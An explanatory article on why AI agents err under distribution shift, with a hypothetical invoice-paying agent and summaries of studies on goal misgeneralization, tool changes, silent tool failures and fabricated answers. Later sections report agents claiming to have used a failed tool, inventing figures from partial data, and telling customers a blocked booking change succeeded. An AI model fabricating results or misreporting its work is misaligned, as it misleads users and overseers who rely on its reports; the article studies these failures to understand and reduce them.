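# Why AI agents make more errors in changing or unfamiliar environments, and what that does to the value of their speed

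## What an AI agent is and what counts as unfamiliar conditions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Agents write software, answer customers and process office paperwork, often much faster than people do. Their reliability depends heavily on how closely their working conditions resemble their training. An agent that almost always succeeds under familiar conditions can fail many times more often after a tool, a data source or a rule changes, and it may keep working just as fast. Machine learning researchers call the general problem distribution shift. It predates today's agents and also affects systems that make a single prediction, such as image classifiers. Agents face added difficulties because each action changes what they have to deal with next. The hours an agent saves are worth less if somebody must then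 find and repair its mistakes.

### The agent loop

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An LLM can only write on its own, so to act it needs tools, which are software it can call on, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. Willison (2025), who had collected 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users, concludes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input.

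Two further features distinguish agents from similar systems. First, an agent decides what to do next, whereas in what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a workflow, programmers fix the order of the steps in code beforehand. Second, people check on an agent far less often than it acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition.

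As a hypothetical example, an AI agent pays a company's supplier invoices. Each invoice takes 20 steps: four to fetch and read the document, four to find the supplier's record and bank details, five to compare the invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, three to convert the currency and work out the tax, and four to schedule the payment and record it. The agent fails on an invoice if it pays the wrong amount, sends the money to the wrong account, or sends no payment by the due date. It fails on 2% of invoices in familiar conditions and 20% in unfamiliar ones. All of these numbers are invented.

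An agent receives a user's request q, then takes actions a₁, a₂ and so on, and gets back observations o₁, o₂ and so on. Before step t, its history is hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). Its policy, the rule it learned in training for choosing the next action from this history, assigns a probability π(aₜ | hₜ) to each possible action. After the agent acts, the action aₜ and the new observation oₜ join the history. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory.

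An agent's mistakes can change what it sees next. If an invoice agent picks the wrong supplier at step 6, it sees the wrong firm's bank details at step 7, and every later check starts from those details. If a chatbot answering a single question misreads the total on one invoice, the next invoice looks the same as it would have anyway. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes this problem for programs that learn to steer a car by copying an expert. Most statistical learning assumes that examples arrive independently from one fixed source. A learner that acts breaks this assumption because its choices affect its later inputs, and after one mistake it may face views that the expert's recordings do not contain. So two agents with different policies can work on the same pile of invoices in the same office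 and meet different situations.

### Three classic kinds of shift

The training distribution is the range of situations a model was trained on and how often each occurred. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones in which the model is used.

Shift does damage because training adjusts a model until its average error is low on the training examples. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that, with enough examples, this average approaches the error the model will make in use, provided that training and use draw on the same distribution. If the distributions differ, a low training error guarantees very little about the error in use.

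If X is the input and Y is the right answer, their joint distribution P(X,Y) is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. It is also the product of P(Y) and P(X|Y). The textbook kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays. In the example from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a program learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
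- Changed frequencies of outcomes, or label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays. A medical-imaging survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), gives the case of a pandemic. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a patient with those symptoms is now more likely to have it.
- A changed relation between input and right answer, called concept shift or concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. The same survey points to certain patchy patterns in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

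Usage varies somewhat. Tamang and colleagues call the last kind "semantic shift" and include in it categories that were absent from training, such as a fox shown to a program that has only learned cats and dogs.

Concept shift is probably the hardest of these to cope with. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, explains that this is because P(Y|X) is what a model is trained to learn. The textbook gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the words "cat" and "dog" swap meanings. The pictures alone could not reveal the swap, so the information would have to come from elsewhere, such as a correction or a notice of the new rule.

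A standard remedy for changed inputs is to give more weight to the training examples that are more common in use. This works only if every situation met in use had some chance of turning up in training, because otherwise there may be no examples to reweight.

Using a model can also cause a shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants who wear Oxfords repay their loans and applicants who wear sneakers default. Once the lender starts basing loan decisions on shoes, every applicant wears Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict who will repay.

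### Shifts peculiar to agents

Changes in the world can affect an agent at more points. OpenAgent, a study of tool-using agents by Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), sorts these changes by the part of the agent's loop they affect.

Users may phrase a familiar request in an unfamiliar way, leave out a detail, or bury the instruction in background. Tools can change too. The change may be cosmetic, such as a parameter key renamed from "arguments" to "args", or a tool may keep its name but behave differently, multiplying by 0.1 instead of 0.5. Tool responses may arrive as a plain table when the agent has only seen structured data, as an error, or as an empty value with no warning. The agent then has to judge whether to try another approach or stop. The whole domain can also change, so that requests, tools and responses all differ and only the underlying structure of the problem stays the same. Syed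 and colleagues also point to problems caused by outdated notes that the agent saved earlier and by histories longer than any in training.

These categories can be used alongside the classic ones, and together they help show whether an agent can notice a change. Suppose the vendor of the multiplying tool changes the factor and writes the new one into the tool's description. The agent's input has changed, but the policy "do what the description says" still gives the right answer. If the vendor changes the factor without updating the description, the same input now calls for a different action, which is concept shift, and the agent has nothing to read that would warn it.

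An odd input also affects more of an agent's work than in the classic picture, where it spoils one answer. At each step, the agent's input is its whole history, so an odd response to step 5 of the invoice task is part of the agent's input at all 15 steps that follow.

### When is a situation out-of-distribution?

Researchers call a situation out-of-distribution if it is rare in or absent from the training distribution, which is a matter of degree. They can look at a small classifier's training set to check, but they usually can't do this for a large language model.

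This is partly because the training set is so large that it is hard to show something is missing from it, especially when a paraphrase would do as well as the original. Secrecy is another reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as "systemically opaque" about training data.

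Even with full disclosure, whether an input counts as unfamiliar would depend on the stage of training. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this difficulty formally. A modern model is first pretrained on a large amount of text. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour, and further stages that use, for instance, people's preferences between answers. Each stage has its own distribution, and the paper defines an input as out-of-distribution for a stage if its probability there falls below a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A coding request in an odd format can therefore be familiar from pretraining but unfamiliar from fine-tuning. The model then has the knowledge it needs but fails to follow the instruction, and more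 knowledge would not help.

Researchers can be nearly certain what is unfamiliar to a model if they build its training set themselves. The experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain practically no typing errors, then puts errors into a chosen share of the words. The limitation is that this is a toy model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, relies on a statistical estimate instead. It estimates with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open models, the training data overlap by no more than 5% with a set of images it treats as unusual. It then uses this estimate as a premise in its argument about closed models, which is reasonable, although their developers may have used quite different training data.

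Most studies of language models and agents settle for one of three substitutes.

The first is material dated after training. A later date alone does not make a situation unfamiliar. A model cannot have read next year's tax guidance, but it may well have read something close to it, and an invoice from next month mostly looks like one from last month.

Researchers can also take a known task, keep its goal, change one thing, such as a label or a factor, and compare success before and after. This gives the clearest evidence about causes because everything else stays the same. But the researcher picks the changes. Some will be more artificial than anything a working agent meets, and others will be less novel than they look. For example, a researcher might rename "arguments" to "args", which plenty of public code already uses.

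The remaining option is to hold out domains, which means training on some subjects, places or groups of users and testing on others. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, combined this with splitting the data by date. They took real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, fine-tuned smaller models on the earlier periods and tested them on later ones. They did the same across groups of users and across places, for example training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California. They also measured the size of each shift, whereas earlier studies had mostly assumed there was one. On their scale, where a score nearer to 0 means a greater difference, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05, so in these data prompts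 differed far more between places than between periods.

Their design also shows the limits of the term "held-out". The researchers kept the test prompts out of the fine-tuning but could not keep similar text out of the pretraining, which they did not control. One of their base models, Qwen2.5, came out in September 2024, after the last of the prompts.

### Four changes for the invoice agent

Here are four changes the invoice agent might face. Each one does harm only if the agent relied on how things were before.

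- A renamed field. An update to the accounting software turns "amount due" into "balance payable". The right payment is the same as before and only the input has changed. A request for the old label will probably return an error or an empty value, which at least gives the agent something to notice.
- A stale exchange rate. The currency service stops updating and keeps returning last week's rate in the usual format. This is a silent failure, a wrong result that arrives in the expected form and without an error message.
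- A new tax rule. From the first of the month some services carry a different rate. An invoice identical to last month's now has a different right answer, which makes this a plain case of concept shift. The agent can get it right only if news of the rule reaches it.
- A new kind of supplier. The company starts to hire freelancers, who send photographed one-page invoices and have no purchase orders. Much of the five-step comparison now has nothing to compare with. The documents, the records and the correct procedure all differ at once, so this comes closest to a shift of domain.

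A single failure rate of 20% for all four is a simplification, since a real renamed field might stop every payment or none. But it shows how unfamiliar invoices can cause a disproportionate share of failures. If all 1,000 invoices are familiar, the agent fails on 20. If 100 of them are unfamiliar, it fails on 20 of those and 18 of the other 900, for a total of 38. More than half of the failures then come from a tenth of the invoices.

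## How training ties an agent's accuracy to the conditions it has seen

The hypothetical invoice agent fails on 2% of familiar invoices and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If a share u of the invoices is unfamiliar, its overall failure rate is 2% × (1 − u) + 20% × u, or 2% + 18% × u. With 1% of the invoices unfamiliar, the rate is 2.18%. Suppose the company then buys a foreign subsidiary, and half of the invoices are now unfamiliar. The rate rises to 11%, about five times as high, even though the model hasn't changed. A manager who watches only the overall rate may well think the agent has broken.

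By the same arithmetic, an agent can score well on a test despite a serious weakness. If 1% of the test invoices are unfamiliar, an agent that fails on all of them has a total failure rate of 2.98% instead of 2.18%. A test on a few hundred invoices would probably be too small to detect the difference.

### What theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a low error in one setting guarantees in another. Their theorem covers rules that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice qualifies for a reduced tax rate. For any such rule h,

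ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

- ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the rule's error rates in the old and the new setting.
- d is a divergence between the inputs of the two settings, as seen by the rules the learner can choose from. Any two of these rules disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. d is twice the largest difference between these shares that any pair of rules produces.
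- λ is the error of the best joint rule. It is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single available rule achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. In the new setting, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree, so ε_new(h) is at most ε_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d above their rate of disagreement in the old setting. In the old setting, they can only disagree where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_old(h*) + ε_new(h*) is λ.

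d reflects changes in the inputs, and λ reflects changes in the relation between inputs and right answers. Suppose a new law moves 30% of invoices from the standard tax rate to the reduced one, and the invoices look exactly as they did before. Then d is 0, but λ is at least 30%, because any single rule must get those invoices wrong either before or after the change. An agent that made no errors under the old law now gets 30% of invoices wrong.

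A company can estimate this sort of divergence without any right answers. Roughly speaking, it trains a second model to tell old invoices from new ones, and the better that model does, the larger the divergence. Estimating λ is harder because it takes right answers from the new setting, which the company often lacks.

The theorem sets only an upper limit on the error, so the error can rise but doesn't have to. ½d can be as large as 1, and then the limit is 100% and rules out nothing. For example, a redesigned invoice template might be very easy to tell from the old one, which makes d large, but an agent that never relied on the layout would do as well as before. Low error on familiar data guarantees low error elsewhere only if d and λ are both small. The theorem also treats the new setting as fixed, whereas an agent's own mistakes partly determine which situations it meets.

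### Many rules fit the same data

The divergence between the old and new settings is large when two rules agree on nearly everything in the old setting but often disagree in the new one. The training data then provide almost no evidence of which rule is right. Suppose that on every invoice in training, the amount due was also the last number on the page. "Pay the amount marked as due" and "pay the last number on the page" would both get a perfect score in training, but the second rule would produce the wrong payment on an invoice with a phone number at the bottom.

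Machine learning researchers use the term underspecification when the training data fit many rules equally well. Some of those rules are shortcuts, which work in training because of a coincidence in the data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. The model may classify any animal on grass as a cow.

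When several rules fit the training data, which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the preferences that come with the type of model and the training method, such as a preference for simple features. A model can learn the wrong rule even when the right one is easy to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) found that even very simple classifiers trained on easy tasks came to rely on misleading cues such as the background. The paper traced this to two kinds of skew, one geometric and one statistical, that such a cue creates in the training data.

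### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a shortcut in an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game with program-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward.

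The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right at random got the coin 55.50% of the time by bumping into it. The agent's small lead might come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

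Langosco and colleagues also checked which shortcut the agent had learned, since "go to the wall" would have fit the training levels as well. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right.

When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But the amount of training variety needed differs between tasks. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then trained further agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

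A cue can also mislead an agent when it matched the reward only imperfectly in training. In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it could use only half of them.

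In all of these games, the agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues think such an agent could be more dangerous than one that stops doing anything sensible. The failure is probably also harder to spot, because an invoice agent that always pays the last amount on the page looks much like one that is working properly.

### OpenAgent: the same problem in a language model

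The agents in these games were small networks with no knowledge beyond their game. A language model has much more general knowledge and can read a description of each tool, so it might depend less on coincidences. The OpenAgent study by Lv and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model.

The model had to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as how far apart two of them are or what a ticket costs. It had 12 tools and needed between one and six steps per question. The researchers replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained two kinds of agent, using 6,050 samples. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating recorded solutions in which everything had gone well. The other learned by reinforcement learning, through trial and error, with a reward that depended mostly on getting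 the right answer.

For the tests, the researchers used 880 further questions about places that were not in the training database. They asked these questions under the original conditions and then under changes in four tiers:

- Perception: understanding the request and the descriptions of the tools.
- Interaction: reacting to what the tools return.
- Reasoning: applying changed rules and working out a new order of steps.
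- Internalization: recognising impossible tasks, and carrying the method over to a new subject.

The table shows the percentage of right answers from the fully trained agents. For tests run separately on several tools, it shows the result for changes to the adult ticket-price tool.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Parameter key renamed | 81.6 | 92.4 |
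| Request buried in small talk | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| A "1" inserted into the tool's name | 66.9 | 90.9 |
| Familiar tool name, different function | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Tool returns an empty value | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Tool names its own replacement | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Discount factor changed from 0.5 to 0.1 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical questions instead of places | 59.2 | 87.8 |

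Renaming a parameter key made almost no difference, but tool names mattered much more, especially for the fine-tuned agent. In the hardest naming test, the ticket-price tool kept its name, but its description now restricted it to service fees, and a new tool supplied ticket prices. The descriptions made clear which tool to use. The fine-tuned agent's accuracy still fell by half, and it used the old tool about five times as often as the agent trained by reinforcement learning. Like the position of the coin, the familiar name had indicated the right action in every training example, so training didn't require the agent to learn anything else.

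The fine-tuned agent also tended to ignore the information its tools returned. In one case, the researchers had changed a discount factor to 0.1, and the agent had to calculate the original price from a discounted price of 18.8. It correctly wrote 18.8 / 0.1, which is 188, but gave the result as 94, the answer for the factor of 0.2 that had applied to children's tickets in training.

The agent trained with reinforcement learning did better than the fine-tuned agent on most of these tests. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that ignores an error message during such training misses out on reward. But this agent had also seen error messages in training, while the fine-tuned agent had only imitated solutions without any, so its advantage may be partly another effect of what each agent had seen. However, small talk around the request lowered its score by 30 percentage points,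 compared with 7 for the fine-tuned agent.

Agents trained with either method lost more than half of their accuracy when the order of the tools was reversed. In training, one tool led from a place's name to its coordinates, another from the coordinates to the phone number, and a third from the phone number back to the name. In the test these links ran the other way, as the tool descriptions made clear, but the transcripts show both agents often acting as if the old order still held. With the order reversed, the untrained model got 20.2% right, compared with 13.4% after 400 steps of fine-tuning and 15.1% after 600, so for a while training on the task made the model worse at this version of it.

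Both agents also gave answers to impossible tasks. In one test, a necessary tool failed permanently with no substitute, so the right response was to refuse. The untrained model refused in 12.2% of cases and the fully fine-tuned agent in 0.2%. After a distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, the fine-tuned agent claimed to have used it and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The agent trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged the failure but then made up a number anyway. Every question in its training had an answer, so it had never been rewarded for refusing.

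### Changing only the training data

These results show that the agents fail after a change, but they don't prove that narrow training data are the cause, because the changed tasks may simply be harder. Lv and colleagues tested the cause by repeating the supervised fine-tuning with the same model and method but different data, an approach they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. Altered examples made up 30% of the new training data. In some, a tool returned an unexpected message and the recorded solution recovered from it. In others, a tool failed permanently and the recorded solution was to stop. In the rest, tools had reworded or slightly garbled names and descriptions.

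After 800 training steps, the agent's accuracy loss on the test with the misleading tool name shrank from 50.4% to 4.1% of its accuracy under the original conditions. The 50.4% corresponds to the fall from 82.3% to 40.8% in the table. In the interaction tier, the loss shrank from 45.3% to 5.3%, and refusals of impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The agent still solved most of the changed tasks that had a solution, so it had not just learned to refuse everything.

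This is good evidence that the training data caused most of these failures. If the changed tasks had been too hard for the model, different examples should not have helped so much.

The researchers also trained the agent on each type of alteration separately, which mainly repaired the matching kind of failure. Training only on unexpected tool messages cut the loss in the interaction tier to 3.2%, but the agent still lost 30.1% on the misleading name and refused only 1.7% of impossible tasks. Training only on tools that failed permanently raised refusals to 99.2% but left large losses everywhere else. The agent therefore seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of surprise, and this helped only to a limited extent with other kinds.

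It is less clear whether the method helps when the order of tools is reversed. The paper's summary reports that the loss in the reasoning tier fell from 28.0% to 9.8%, and describes that tier's test as reversing the order. But the 28.0% matches the detailed results for the medical questions. With the order reversed, the fine-tuned agent had lost about 52%.

The study also used only one small model from 2024, so it can't show whether larger models with more varied training have the same problem. The environment was artificial, with 12 tools, and the researchers invented the changes themselves. When they repeated the main tests with a real driving-distance service from the Chinese map provider Amap, the trends were the same. The failures therefore don't seem to come from the simulated tool responses, although the researchers checked this with only one real tool.

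### Does higher accuracy carry over?

Training can improve an agent under both original and changed conditions even as the gap between them widens. Between steps 40 and 280 of reinforcement learning, the OpenAgent model rose from 54.0% to 91.4% under original conditions and from 44.2% to 64.3% with the misleading tool name. The gap grew from about 10 points to 27.

Image classifiers often show a very regular version of this pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and tested each in an old and a new setting. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the models lay close to a straight line for many different shifts. Accuracy in the old setting usually explained more than 97% of the variation in accuracy in the new one. These shifts included satellite images from later years and new photographs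 that other researchers had collected in nearly the same way as the originals.

On these shifts, models with equal accuracy in the old setting mostly have similar accuracy in the new one, though the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would allow them to differ greatly. This challenges the idea that accuracy on familiar data is no guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data.

But the line generally runs below the point of equal accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that training on more data from the old setting moved a model up the line without lifting it off. They also worked out a simplified mathematical model in which such a line arises:

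Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve, and s is a constant that depends on the shift. One of their simulations used s = 0.7. With that value, a model with 98% accuracy in the old setting would have about 92.5% in the new one, and a model with 99.9% would have about 98.5%. The better model fails less often in both settings, but its failure rate rises about fifteenfold when the setting changes, compared with less than fourfold for the weaker model. So models can improve steadily in both settings even when the ratio between the two failure rates is large.

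In some cases, a model's accuracy in familiar conditions doesn't predict its accuracy in new ones. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

Later studies tied many such breakdowns to shortcuts. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the line relating accuracy in the old setting to accuracy in the new one bends into a moon shape when the training data contain a misleading cue. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers combined a misleading cue with wrong labels on some training examples. With enough wrong labels, the models that did better in the old setting did worse in the new one. On satellite images, stopping the training before the models memorised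 the wrong labels restored the usual line. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) found inverse relations in real data too.

Averaging can also partly produce the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent groups of examples within standard test sets where the pattern fails. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall diagnoses did worse on some groups of patients, including those with an enlarged central chest cavity. An invoice agent could likewise improve on unfamiliar invoices overall while getting worse on those from freelancers.

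*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets leave out the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. If every cow in the new photographs still stands on grass, a model that relies on grass will look robust. The straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data then describes those test sets accurately, but it is weak evidence about a shift that breaks the shortcut.

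Agents' performance in one setting seems less closely tied to their performance in another than it is for image classifiers, although there is much less data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the correlation between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. These benchmarks are very different from each other, so this is a harder test than most of the comparisons for image classifiers. The paper also discusses a planning contest in which teams that ranked higher on the public tasks tended to rank higher on the private ones, but scores on the private tasks were 11.3 points lower on average.

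Experiments that train an agent in one environment and test it in others have had mixed results. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in one environment usually helped somewhat in others, though much less than in the one used for training. In one exception, models with 7 billion parameters were trained on BabyAI, a simple game of following instructions, and their score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 28.59 to 10.25. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents improved a lot in their training environment but often got worse in others.

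*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) reports the most favourable result. It trained agents to search for information in fictional worlds. In new worlds of the same size that shared no facts with the training data, the agents did as well as in the original world at every level of difficulty. In worlds ten times as large, they did slightly worse. Memorised facts would have been useless in the new worlds, so the agents must have learned how to search. But the same kind of searching still worked in those worlds. For the invoice agent, this is closer to receiving invoices from new suppliers in the usual format than to having the steps of its work reversed.

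## How an agent notices a change and revises its plan

When a change breaks an agent's usual method, the agent can still finish the task if it works out what changed and tries another method. For example, if the accounting software has renamed its "amount due" field, the invoice agent has to notice that the empty value it gets back is odd, find out that the field was renamed, and request it by the new name. Researchers commonly split this process into encountering the change, noticing it, diagnosing its cause and revising the plan. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different fix. Telling an agent to check its data more carefully won't help if it already sees the problem but keeps repeating the same command.

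### Meeting the evidence

An agent can notice a change only if something it reads shows evidence of it. Because the agent chooses its own actions, it partly controls whether it sees that evidence.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a simulated airline. The agent submitted a customer's change to a flight reservation and the tool returned "success", but the researchers had blocked the update. Looking up the reservation afterwards would have shown the old flight.

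In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false message, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. In 57 of those runs it never saw evidence that the message was false, in 27 it saw the evidence only after relying on the message, and in only 17 had it already seen the evidence. The five models differed widely. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the message once, while DeepSeek-v4-pro never saw the reservation in its 30 runs and relied on the message every time.

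Some of this apparent care came from the interface. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the agent did a look-up in only 18 of 115 runs, down from 61. The evidence no longer arrived in time in any run, and the agent relied on the false message in all 115, up from 76.

Evidence doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In another test, the researchers changed the date of a return flight so that it contradicted the outbound flight in the same record. The agent used the wrong date in all 149 runs, even though it had enough information to detect the error.

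### Loud failures and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice a fault separately from what they do next. The study used 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. Six models attempted them. They came from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and each family supplied an ordinary model and a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers. There were 1,920 trials in all. In four-fifths of them, Kraishan's software was set to tamper with a tool once during the task, in one of four ways:

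- The tool timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and the agent got a message that it was unavailable.
- The tool rejected a parameter name, as if somebody had renamed it.
- The tool returned a wrong value in the usual form, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

A separate language model then read the tool's result and the agent's reply, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told whether there had been a fault. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, its judgments matched the hand coding 85.9% of the time.

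Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

The rates for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters were within half a point of each other, even though these faults call for quite different responses. Agents therefore seem to react mainly to the error message. To catch a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something it knows, for example that a car's fuel level can't exceed the size of its tank.

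If 1 in 100 tool results were silently wrong and an agent objected at the rates Kraishan found, then out of 10,000 results it would object to about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and 2,653 of the 9,900 right ones. Only about 2% of its objections would be justified. The rest would be false alarms, and a person who had to read every objection would probably soon stop reading them.

Kraishan also tried adding a line to the two Claude models' instructions that told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. This made no difference, as the agents noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it. Kraishan tested only one wording on one family of models, so other prompts might do better.

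Most of the faults had little measurable effect on how the tasks ended. Kraishan counted an agent as having recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. These models choose their actions partly at random, so even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. Recovery was 59.6% after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after a wrong value, all within the normal variation between runs.

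Wrong values can still do harm. If an agent reads a wrong number and passes it on to the user, Kraishan's measure doesn't count this harm because the environment hasn't changed. The invoice agent would pay the wrong amount if it used an outdated exchange rate. PlanBench-XL, a test of planning with many tools, found that silent failures did the most harm.

### How partial data become a confident answer

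Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded agents' final responses to the user. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and commands, and introduced nine types of fault. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. Kaynar and colleagues call the last outcome fabrication.

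The rate of fabrication varied more with the type of fault than with the choice of model. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750.

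These faults affected different tasks and tools, so the researchers also ran a comparison that kept the tool and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a plain statement that the data were unavailable.

The records suggest that agents make up answers because they don't notice a problem with the data, rather than because they have tried repeatedly to get it and run out of options. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. It took the first response as complete and built its answer on it, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help with partial data, because the agent didn't know that anything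 was missing.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a different approach, in which software around the agent detects when a tool breaks its contract and points the agent to ways to recover. The gains came mostly in cases where the fault prevented the agent from finishing. The software catches only violations defined in advance.

### Quiet changes after a software update

Software updates are a common source of changes that produce no error message. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript platform Node.js and the database SQLite. In one, a function that adds up numbers became slightly more accurate, so its results no longer matched totals already stored in a ledger, though programs that used it still ran without an error.

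The researchers asked models to repair programs affected by such changes, then studied the check that decides whether a repair is good enough to release. In the main experiment, models assembled their repairs from prepared fragments of code, so the researchers could list every possible wrong repair and count how many would pass the check.

A check on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs because those inputs did not test the behaviour that had changed. Adding one unusual input, chosen using the release note, cut this to 6.5%, and the check still blocked only 1.0% of correct repairs. When the researchers added wrong repairs designed to match the old program on typical inputs, 16.8% of those still passed the improved check.

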